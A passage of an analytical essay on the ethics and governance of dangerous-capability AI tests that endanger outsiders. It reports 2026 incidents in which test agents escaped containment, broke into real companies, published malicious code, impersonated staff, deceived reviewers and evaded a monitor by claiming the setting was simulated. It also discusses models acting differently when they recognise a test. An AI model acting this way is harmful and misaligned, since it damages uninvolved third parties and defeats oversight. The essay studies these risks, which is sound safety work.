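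Most of the other considerations point the opposite way. When deaths are scattered, testers can stop after the first few, so the real toll may be well below ten. Hospitals can cope, and the survivors can mourn and rebuild. None of this is possible if 10 million people die together, and if the group is all of humanity, the future is lost as well. A standard based only on individual claims overlooks these losses because they aren't part of any one person's share of the risk. A committee should therefore look separately at the highest risk to any one person, the total expected harm and the chance of a very large disaster, since an experiment can do well on two of these and badly on the third.

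Imposing risk without consent is an unsolved problem outside research ethics too. *Does benefit justify research with children?* treats it as part of a general problem that also arises in flood relief and the storage of radioactive waste. The paper adds that ethical theories contain much about harming people but very little about imposing a mere risk of harm.

### What could stand in for consent

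One way to respect people who can't be asked individually is to consult their community. American regulators require this for some emergency research, such as trials on unconscious patients, where researchers can't get consent in time. The researchers must consider the community's views but don't have to follow them.

Testers could consult organisations that represent open-source maintainers. They might learn that maintainers mind wasted time much less than attempts to deceive them, and change the test accordingly. But no such organisation can consent for a maintainer who has never heard of it, and the agent may pick somebody who would have refused. Steel points out that if researchers needed permission from the individuals at risk, the community's agreement would have to be unanimous and any member could withdraw it at any time. For the pathogen model, there is no community to approach.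 Steel observes that the group that medical research might affect, taken literally, includes nearly every living and future person, and nobody knows how to consult them.

Consultation can also go badly. Steel describes trials in Cambodia and Cameroon in the early 2000s that tested whether a drug could prevent HIV infection. Both teams consulted local people. In Cambodia, people at the public meetings demanded insurance to cover them after the trial, which the American funder couldn't promise. In Cameroon, the researchers kept the identities of the women they interviewed confidential, which fed rumours of a cover-up. The authorities eventually cancelled both trials.

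Notice is a weaker requirement than consultation. SACHRP suggests that committees consider informing non-subjects about possible harm, but accepts that this may be impracticable or unnecessary when the risk is low. A warning helps when people can act on it. For example, the partner of a patient who has had radiation treatment can keep a safe distance for a few days. If maintainers had been told that an unfiltered agent would be online from 25 to 28 July, they could have done little except be suspicious of every contributor, as they should be already. The notice might also have spoiled the test by making the targets more alert than usual, and a public notice about a dangerous pathogen model would help thieves find it.

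Telling third parties afterwards is more practical. Jamrozik and Selgelid mention that public health staff could analyse the genes of locally circulating strains to find out whether one had spread from an infection study. Testers could similarly keep complete logs and put a recognisable mark on everything an agent sends out, then tell the people the agent reached. Being told lets victims repair the damage and complain, but it gives them no say in whether to take the risk.

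Compensating third parties has a precedent in the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers observed men with syphilis, some of whose families probably caught the disease from them. Beginning in 1975, according to SACHRP, the government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren. In doing so, the government acknowledged that the researchers owed something to people who had never been subjects, though paying them afterwards did not make the study acceptable.

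A compensation fund seems feasible and fair for cyber evaluations. A maintainer could claim for the hours spent dealing with an agent, and a company for the cost of cleaning up its systems. The main obstacle is proof, because a victim may never discover that an attack came from a test. Good logs would help if testers had to disclose them.

Compensation cannot work in the pathogen case. Suppose that each death costs $10 million. If the ten expected deaths are independent, the bill will be around $100 million, which a large developer could pay or insure against. If all 10 million people die at once, the bill will be $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output. No developer could pay that, so a promise to compensate is worthless in the only case where anybody would need it. A developer that knows it could never pay also has less reason to take care, since bankruptcy limits its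 loss.

Steel argues that researchers who follow the laws of a reasonably democratic state already have permission from the public as a whole, in the sense that matters. People decide together how others may drive near them or build above them, and they can decide about research in the same way. Democratic governments, though imperfect, consider a wider range of interests than any advisory board could. Consulting a particular community may still be valuable, but it isn't usually required before research goes ahead.

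Authorisation by law is the most promising substitute for the consent of people whom nobody can identify beforehand, because a law can cover them all without naming anyone. But it is weaker for dangerous-capability experiments than for medical trials. Medical researchers work under detailed rules, which the public can change if it dislikes them. No comparable body of law covers how much risk an AI test may impose on outsiders, and the lack of one is poor evidence that the public permits that risk. Even a law that allowed evaluations in general would not obviously authorise an agent to try to trick a stranger.

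Experiments can also endanger people in other countries, who have no vote on the testing policy. AISI answers to the British public, but an agent with open internet access can reach a maintainer in any country, and a pathogen can spread worldwide. Medical research can also put foreigners in this position, but it usually endangers people near the clinic first, whereas an online agent can reach people abroad as easily as people nearby. An international agreement could reduce this problem, but people in countries that didn't join would still have no say.

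Steel also considers people whose government can't speak for them, and compares them to an unconscious patient with no family. A doctor may treat such a patient if waiting would do harm and almost anybody would want the treatment. Steel's example is a study of reflective coatings that keep houses cool in hot countries, which hardly anyone would oppose on principle. A test on a sealed network may be similarly uncontroversial, but people would disagree about a live test of an unfiltered agent. Some of those it could reach would think the knowledge worth the risk, while others would rather nobody built the model at all.

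## Whether the risks and benefits can be estimated

All of these standards require an estimate of how likely an experiment is to harm people, and most also require an estimate of how valuable its results will be. AISI's July evaluation was one of several tests in 2026 that reached outsiders, so there is now some evidence about harm, but much less about the value of results.

### The other incidents of 2026

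Anthropic has disclosed four cases from its own testing. In each, a Claude model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, which required breaking into a fictional target and retrieving a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Anthropic counts seven runs across the four cases, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

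In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, which happened to share a name with the fictional target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The company later said that the model had also deleted records. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on the main public site for Python software. The code was up for less than an hour, but 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In a third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real. In the fourth, which dates from January, an early version of Claude Opus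 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

OpenAI's most serious case also happened in July. The company was measuring the hacking skill of several models, with reduced safeguards, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. The agents got past the controls that should have kept them offline and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they obtained limited private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset, but did not affect OpenAI's customer data. OpenAI had earlier stated (2026) that the models also got into four accounts on other online services. The company names near-impossible tasks as one of the main causes. 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with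 each other during the attack.

Irregular, the firm that built the exercises in Anthropic's four cases, was also involved in incidents at OpenAI, Google and Meta. An OpenAI model exploited a real website that had the same name as a fictional target, and OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular has found no impact beyond that site's data. In May, Google's Gemini entered the protected systems of three companies. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) quotes Google as saying that the model did no damage and stopped once it determined that the companies were real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that Gemini reportedly took no information. Meta has confirmed that Irregular was involved in its incident, according to The Record.

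Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the incidents its customers disclosed to the same issue. A made-up company name matched a real web domain, and some test environments had internet access by mistake. Models from several developers attacked that domain, so the developers' separate announcements partly describe attacks on the same victim.

The incidents continued after these disclosures. In October, agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* lists three events during an outside alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs, and reports that the agents accessed no private data. An alignment evaluation examines how a model behaves, so even tests that aren't about hacking can endanger outsiders.

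### What the counts can prove

In July, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate would probably be between 4% and 15%. The rate of harm could be much lower than the rate of unsanctioned action. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm in any run, but 122 runs are too few to rule out a low rate of harm.

Suppose each run has probability *p* of causing harm. The chance that *n* independent runs all pass without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly ask how large *p* could be before a clean record would be surprising, meaning less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving gives, to a close approximation,

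*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

None of the 122 runs in AISI's evaluation caused harm. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate is therefore about 2.5% per run (3 ÷ 122). At that rate, a team could expect two or three harmful runs in the next hundred.

To support a claim that the risk is below 1 in 1 million per run, a team would need about 3 million runs without an incident. At ten hours each, with 10,000 agents running at a time, that would take about four months. A large developer might be able to afford it. But to test whether an unfiltered agent is safe on the open internet, the team would have to run it there 3 million times, and those runs would carry the very risk it is trying to estimate.

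The calculation also assumes that testers notice every harm. If they notice only a fraction *d* of harms, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*). AISI's record would rule out only a harm rate above 5% if its staff would have noticed half of all harms, and above 25% if they would have noticed one in ten.

Several of the 2026 cases suggest that testers and victims miss a lot. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into did not notice until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic's own first search missed the January case. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's public list of its agents' misbehaviour had 19 entries by mid-October (unrelated to the 19 actions that AISI counted). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*,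 reports that most of them happened in May or June but that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model made a payment from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet during a test in June, and OpenAI did not find out until September.

Outsiders have found further activity by rogue agents. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports traces of agents at work at least two months before the earliest incidents then known, and links some of the activity it covers to OpenAI. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that had targeted Australian government sites and others, possibly as part of an evaluation. Some records no longer existed or were inaccessible, so public information could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data. "No known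 harm" is therefore weak evidence that an experiment was harmless unless the testers also show that they would have detected harm.

The choice of runs to count makes an even bigger difference. AISI saw unsanctioned actions in about 1 run in 12. Anthropic first found break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs where Claude could have obtained internet access, or about 1 in 23,500. Irregular reports a rate below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, many from work unrelated to hacking, and still had only seven bad runs. That works out to about 1 in 69 million, though Anthropic doesn't give this rate.

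AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times the one from Anthropic's first review. In the dispute over pandemic pathogens, the two sides' estimates differed by about as much, and they too disagreed mainly about which record to use. The gap here is partly because AISI counted every unsanctioned action, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. Most of Anthropic's cyber tests also have no internet connection. AISI's rate is therefore the better guide for a team planning to give an unfiltered agent live internet access, although it comes from a small sample.

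### Why a long clean record may mean little

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, but runs share prompts, networks and mistakes. The four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same company for the same reason. Agents can also influence each other, as they did in AISI's evaluation and, on a large scale, in the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents in that incident exchanged messages when they should have been isolated, and that 700 of them joined the attack. These were hardly 700 independent failures, and 700 clean runs from before the agents made contact would likewise have been poor evidence that the next 700 would be clean.

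Researchers who study patients in the same clinic or pupils in the same school make a rough correction for shared influences:

effective runs = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of runs in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between runs in the same group, from 0 to 1. If AISI's 122 runs came in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much evidence as 42 independent runs, and the limit on the harm rate would rise from 2.5% to 7%. If one hidden fault determined the result of every run, the correlation would be close to 1, and 3 million clean runs would provide little more evidence than one.

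The record is even less reliable for predicting how a new model will behave. Anthropic re-created the conditions of the incidents in simulation and measured how often its models took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Opus 4.7 did so in 22% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 39% and Mythos 5 in 82%. A tester who had used Opus 4.7's rate to predict Mythos 5's would have been too low by a factor of almost four. Extrapolating the upward trend would also have failed, because the rate fell to 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1.

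A safety record that a tester builds up on one version of a model might not apply to another, even if their training differs only at a late stage. For example, Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible, and another version without them. It released the second version, partly because staff found it more usable. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

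Splitting the risk into steps and estimating each one separately may work better than counting whole runs. Suppose a network seal fails in 1 run out of 10,000, and an agent that gets out attacks someone 82% of the time. The chance of an attack is then about 1 in 12,000 per run, and a team can calculate this without exposing outsiders to an attack. But the steps have to be independent. A team can measure how often a seal fails on its own, but in the Hugging Face case the agents made it fail, so the 1 in 10,000 would have to come from tests in which a capable agent was trying to get out.

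Estimates of how well a monitor works have a similar weakness. Anthropic tested one of its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Anthropic reports that its newer live monitors catch these behaviours reliably, but the older monitor's results show how much a monitor's success rate can depend on the model it is monitoring.

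### Models that recognise a test

A simulated test can measure risk without endangering anybody if the model behaves as it would in reality. Anthropic's simulations give some reason to doubt that it does. In every run where a model did something severely harmful, it had reasoned that the situation was fake in some way. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. Because the situation was in fact simulated, the 82% does not predict what the model would do on the live internet. Anthropic also warns that its automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour, and that nobody knows how often the same conditions arise in ordinary use.

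In the real incidents, models made the opposite mistake and treated the live internet as a simulation. Anthropic suggests that a model trained largely in simulations may lean towards that conclusion whenever it is unsure. But a model's stated belief doesn't determine how it will act. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic said its models had believed they were in an exercise, but by September it regretted basing such a strong claim on what the models wrote.

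A model could also behave better when it recognises a test, and so look safer than it is. Both effects can be very large. The table shows two invented models that each treat 90% of simulated runs and 10% of live runs as tests.

| | Reckless in tests | Careful in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attack rate when it treats the setting as a test | 30% | 0.1% |
| Attack rate when it treats the setting as real | 1% | 5% |
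| Overall rate in simulation | 27% | 0.6% |
| Overall rate on the live internet | 4% | 4.5% |

The two models are about equally dangerous to outsiders, but their rates in simulation differ by a factor of about 46. A team can't correct for this with a fixed safety margin, because it doesn't know whether the simulated rate is too high or too low. It could check how often the model's written reasoning mentions a possible test, but that reasoning doesn't always include what drives the model's behaviour.

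### What a test is worth

A test is useful to the extent that its result could change what someone does. Anthropic, for example, uses its cyber evaluations to design safeguards and decide how to release models safely.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new model has a dangerous hacking ability. If it does, releasing it with ordinary safeguards will cost the public $500 million. Strong safeguards would prevent that loss but cost the developer $20 million in business. Without a test, the expected loss under ordinary safeguards is 2% of $500 million, or $10 million. That is less than $20 million, so a developer that counted the public's losses as its own would choose ordinary safeguards. With a test, the developer would use strong safeguards only if the test found the ability. If the test gives no false alarms, its value depends on how often it misses a dangerous model.

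| Test | Chance of missing the ability | Expected total cost | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $10 million | – |
| Simulated | 30% | $3.28 million | $6.72 million |
| Live | 10% | $1.36 million | $8.64 million |
| Perfect | 0% | $0.4 million | $9.6 million |

These hypothetical numbers show how to weigh the cost of missing a capability against the cost of looking for it. The live test is worth $1.92 million more than the simulated one. In the earlier negligence example, live access added $316,000 to outsiders' expected losses, so a team using both sets of numbers could justify the live test. But this depends on the miss rates, because each percentage-point reduction is worth $96,000. The live test is justified only if its miss rate is at least 3.3 percentage points lower than the simulated test's, and hardly any team could estimate its miss rates that precisely.

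The value of a test also depends on what the developer would have done without it. If the chance of a dangerous ability is 10% instead of 2%, the expected loss under ordinary safeguards is $50 million, and the developer will use the strong ones even without a test. A perfect test is then worth $18 million, almost twice as much as before, but all of that is business the developer gets to keep, because the strong safeguards would have protected the public anyway. The simulated test raises the public's expected loss from zero to $15 million, because a dangerous model that passed it would be released with ordinary safeguards. A committee that looked only at the total value would miss this, and might let a developer put the public at risk to save itself money.

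Some tests can't affect a release. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Testing it might still have helped the company decide who could use it internally, or predict what later models could do. Those benefits are smaller than the benefit of keeping a dangerous product off the market.

Competition also reduces the value of testing. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If the $500 million loss in the example would build up over two years, and a rival's model makes the same attacks possible after six months, strong safeguards prevent only about $125 million of it. The value of a perfect test then falls from $9.6 million to $2.1 million, although advance warning would also help defenders prepare.

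These are still the easy cases to estimate, because the losses are large but limited. If a missed capability could cause a catastrophe, the test's value again depends on a guess about a tiny probability.

### Live and simulated tests

Irregular, like AISI, argues that a realistic test sometimes needs internet access. This is plausible, but the firm has a commercial interest in such tests and gives no measurement of how much internet access changes the results. OpenAI takes the Hugging Face incident as evidence that the abilities its models had shown on simulated networks also work against real systems. This gives only limited support to live testing, because it implies that the simulations had been a good guide to the models' skill.

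Simulations have been a worse guide to behaviour. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would act. Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. After the accidents revealed that combination, Anthropic built an offline simulation of it, which reproduced the critical behaviours from its own incidents and AISI's, including attempts to deceive human code reviewers.

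The evidence from Anthropic's simplified version of the Hugging Face attack is harder to interpret. None of Anthropic's released models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs. The test used easy steps to measure willingness rather than skill. It involved only Claude models, so it doesn't show whether a simulation would have warned OpenAI about its own models.

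The best way to find out what realism adds would be to give the same model the same tasks repeatedly in both settings. The 2026 incidents cannot provide this comparison because the models, tasks and safeguards all differed. The live runs would also carry the risks that the comparison is supposed to help judge, unless the targets were companies that had agreed to take part. At least one developer has decided that it can do without live access for now. Forlini reports that OpenAI has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

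### Whether the incidents count for or against testing

The testers mostly see the incidents as a reason to keep testing. Irregular says they show the need for rigorous evaluations, and AISI says the behaviour it found is exactly what it exists to uncover. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". They have a point, because nobody had shown before 2026 how far these models would go against real people and companies. Without the tests, developers might have learned this from the behaviour of a customer's agent, although Anthropic thinks the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened in its own cases.

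*An AI Security Facepalm*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, concludes instead that developers must prove that a test environment can contain the abilities they deliberately expose. OpenAI's timeline supports this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. After an outage, the company opened a security incident on 5 July, but the people leading the response didn't know about the messages or understand what they meant. OpenAI then restarted its cyber evaluations, and within a week the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. At Anthropic, the earliest case went unnoticed from January to August. The company says it would have found the problem sooner if it had checked the internet connections beforehand and monitored the runs live, neither of which required a scientific breakthrough.

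It is quite possible that the tests were needed and that nobody was ready to run them. But, as with AISI's evaluation, testers can't justify the experiments by discoveries they hadn't planned to make, some of which came to light only when somebody searched old records. If people treat an accident as proof that testing is necessary and an uneventful run as proof that it is safe, no result could count against a testing programme. It would be fairer to count all the harm an experiment does, but to count as benefits only the answers to questions its designers wrote down in advance.

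## Who should decide whether an experiment goes ahead

Testers can write down in advance what they want to learn and how much they are willing to risk, but they can also reinterpret both once a run gets interesting. A limit is therefore reliable only if someone other than the experimenter can apply it. For the July evaluation, AISI itself chose the open internet connection, judged the risk acceptable and ran the test. AI companies mostly work the same way, and the changes they made after the 2026 incidents have largely left that arrangement in place.

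### The options

The best argument for review inside the laboratory is that a developer's own staff know best what the model did last week, how its safeguards work and who can switch it off. They can discuss this without giving secrets to outsiders, and they can act within the hour. At OpenAI, a safety advisory group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and advises the company's leaders on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI also has a governance framework that follows Californian and European law, but its risk assessments apply to released models and only in some cases to models in internal use. A dangerous test of an unreleased model could therefore easily fall outside both the deployment procedure and the framework.

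An independent committee for AI experiments would have no stake in the result. It could include someone who represents the people at risk, such as an open-source maintainer. If it reviewed proposals from several laboratories, it could also spot mistakes they share. In 2026, models from several developers attacked the same real web domain because of a fault in Irregular's exercises, and a committee that had heard about the first attack might have prevented the others.

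A government evaluator answers to the public, at least indirectly, and AISI argues that state bodies can bring special expertise and information to tests relevant to national security. However, running tests is a separate job from deciding which tests may go ahead, and AISI's July incident shows that a government tester needs a reviewer as much as a company does.

AISI would also find it hard to forbid a developer anything. It has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). That goodwill looked fragile in September, when Kelly (2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). According to a newspaper report relayed by The Straits Times (2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s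 testing of AI models*), the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with AISI before release, then dropped the request in October. By December AISI was testing OpenAI's newest models on its hardest cyber range, according to Kovacs (2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*).

The American government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has similar limits. The White House completed a framework for testing models' hacking ability in August, but *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) stresses that companies can decline to take part. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that the White House told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations. There may be good security reasons for that, but the public can't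 judge CAISI's work without seeing its findings.

Licensing is the only option that binds an unwilling laboratory. A licensing body could inspect laboratories, withdraw permission from careless ones, and keep the running total of risk that a shared numerical ceiling requires. Cybersecurity Dive reported earlier in 2026 that the Trump administration was considering mandatory government reviews of all new models. Such a review would be a licence to release a model. It would probably lead to more dangerous-capability testing, since developers would need results to show the government, but it wouldn't by itself make the tests safer. A licence to experiment would have to cover the laboratory, its containment and the kinds of test it may run.

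### Practice at the end of 2026

AISI restarted most of its evaluations in October after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and rethinking test design, as it had promised. Several of its teams made the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber-defence agency. AISI describes this work as only the first phase.

AISI therefore decided for itself when it was ready to restart. Its condition was that it had finished certain work, which is easier to check than a claim about probabilities but doesn't show how much risk remains. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, but hopes to help establish good practice that could later become formal standards.

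OpenAI has stopped and restarted work several times. Earlier in the year it withdrew a long-running model from internal use because the model had taken unwanted actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff built new tests from the failures, added monitoring, and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and staff judged all those they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

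The Hugging Face attack in July led to a wider pause. OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then approved restarts one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August, pending more evidence from smaller runs that the model would behave as intended. These expensive decisions are the best evidence that in-house review can restrain a laboratory.

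OpenAI also set a rule for stopping. Its monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule rightly makes pausing the default. But an agent could still act for about an hour after detection, longer than Mythos 5's harmful code took to reach 15 real systems.

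On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that the company can now halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. That shortens the last step of a shutdown, but a person or program still has to notice the problem and give the order.

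During the September pause OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, although it treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now. The details in 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, are stricter than one might expect:

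- A colleague outside the authorship of the safety case writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the training team has to answer.
- The reviewers are senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.
- The company tells affected third parties as soon as possible, and publishes its findings after a serious incident.

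The veto is the most valuable part of the guidelines because it lets a single worried reviewer stop the work. But everyone who holds the veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines were also written for training runs, so it is unclear how far they apply to dangerous-capability experiments.

Australia's official guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, applies more directly to these experiments. It covers organisations that test models' hacking ability, including with safeguards reduced or switched off. It is written mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, such as chief information security officers. Under the guidance, they should limit the agent's permissions, give it credentials that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. None of the four key actions at the top of the guidance sets a limit on how much risk to accept.

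| | Who decides | By what criterion | Stated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's restart in October | AISI | Completion of the three promised changes | No level of risk in the restart condition |
| OpenAI's alert rule | Its safety, security and research staff | Whether a serious alert is a false alarm | 30 minutes to rule it out |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Whether the safety case convinces them | A time limit for answering alerts |
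| Australian guidance | The testing organisation's senior leaders | Threat modelling and working controls | No level of risk among the key actions |

The only numbers are time limits for staff to react when something goes wrong. There is no numerical limit on how likely that is allowed to be.

### How biologists set their rules

Biologists faced a similar decision in 1974, soon after learning to splice DNA from one organism into another. The biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. Nobody had been hurt, and the letter had no legal force, but scientists largely complied.

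In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to restart the paused research. They sorted experiments by estimated hazard into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and matched each class with stricter containment. The containment was partly physical, such as sealed cabinets and air pressure that keeps germs in, and partly biological, using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They agreed that a few experiments, including ones with highly dangerous pathogens, should wait. The National Institutes of Health made these ideas conditions of its grants in 1976, and later relaxed many of them as evidence of safety accumulated.

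AI testers could copy much of how biologists classify and contain risky experiments. They can place an unfiltered agent with live internet access in a higher risk class than a written quiz without knowing the precise probability of harm, and a sealed network is a reasonable counterpart to a sealed cabinet. Biological containment, which relies on weakened organisms, is harder to copy. Biologists can still study a gene in a weakened bacterium, but testers can't find out what the full model is capable of by testing a weakened version.

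Asilomar was also flawed because its rules were written mostly by people who wanted to do the experiments, and they left deliberate misuse off the agenda. Later American rules brought in outsiders. An institution that takes federal money for this work must have a biosafety committee of at least five members, including two who represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. A separate law requires laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and toxins to register with the government and get its approval before certain experiments.

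Oversight of research that could make a pathogen more dangerous has been less settled. In 2014 the American government paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a health department review for work that might create a potential pandemic pathogen. Among other conditions, reviewers had to find that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method could answer the question equally well. The second condition is close to comparing complete experimental designs, and it doesn't require a numerical limit on risk.

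The government's broader 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that required a replacement within 120 days and a pause in federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the replacement was in place. Institutions that break the new rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a replacement. Until one is in force, the pause takes the place of the planned review procedure. The rules on registered pathogens and the local biosafety committees don't depend on the replacement policy.

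The virologist Angela Rasmussen thinks AI companies compare badly with virology laboratories. Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, retells the year's AI incidents as if they had happened in virology. In this version, new viruses repeatedly leak from a few laboratories and infect rival laboratories and a foreign government. The laboratories admit to the leaks late and go on regulating themselves. Real virologists, Rasmussen writes, work under institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, and "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks".

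The comparison with virology is fair on the question of who decides. A virologist who wants to work with a dangerous pathogen needs approval from outside the research team, and often from outside the institution. The claim that virology forbids catastrophic risks is less convincing. Governments funded the kind of work that Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed with Fouchier, and no rule settled who was right about the expected deaths. American oversight also depends heavily on federal funding, so parts of it may not apply to privately funded work.

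AI testing differs from virology in other ways too. An altered virus never exists if the virologist decides not to make it, but a model that goes untested still exists, and its developer may release it to millions of people. This gives AI testers an additional reason to accept some risk, though only when the test could affect the release. Virologists also usually know roughly how dangerous an organism is before they start, while AI testers run the experiment to find out how dangerous the model is. Finally, an escaped virus can spread on its own, whereas in the incidents so far testers could mostly end the activity by shutting down the runs. That difference would disappear if a model could copy itself elsewhere.

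### Proposals for reviewing AI experiments

Few people have proposed anything like an ethics committee for dangerous-capability experiments, and the IRB-like policy mentioned earlier is partly about what researchers might do to the AI.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review covers risks to society that an institutional review board would ignore. Researchers in one of the university's main AI funding programmes must complete the review before they can receive their grant. They describe what could go wrong and how they will reduce the danger, and a panel responds. In the first year the panel considered 41 proposals, and 58% of the researchers who answered a survey felt the review had influenced their design. That suggests such a review can change research without stopping it. But these were academic proposals, and the panel had leverage because the grants depended on its review. A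 frontier developer pays for its own experiments, so a committee would need some other leverage, such as a law, an insurer's conditions or a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.

Another proposal, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), would grade outside testers' access to models by risk. It draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. It lists six types of access, from sending a model questions to inspecting its internal workings, its training data or the computers it runs on. For each type, it rates the severity of seven security risks, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work ends. It then matches the risks with technical, procedural or contractual controls and assigns responsibility to the developer, the tester or both.

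The scheme follows the logic of Asilomar by requiring stricter controls for more dangerous access. It would help guard against the theft of an unfiltered model, a danger ethics committees know little about. But it would have done little about AISI's July incident. Hurel and colleagues leave out testing by government regulators, and none of their seven categories covers an agent attacking strangers during an authorised test. Even if a developer gave a tester the right level of access, the test could still harm a maintainer. Google also supported the project, and developers have an interest in a scheme that protects their models first.

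A committee could grade experiments on both the tester's access to the model, as Hurel and colleagues propose, and the model's access to the world. An experiment that scored high on either scale would go to a full review, while one that scored low on both would need only a form.

### Objections to outside review

Delay is the objection that testers raise most readily, and medical researchers have complained about slow ethics committees for decades. A developer may have only a few weeks to test a model before release, so a slow committee might mean that nobody does the test. Most tests wouldn't need a full review, though. Suppose a laboratory proposes 200 experiments a year. If screening takes one hour each, and ten of them need five reviewers for 20 hours apiece, the total is

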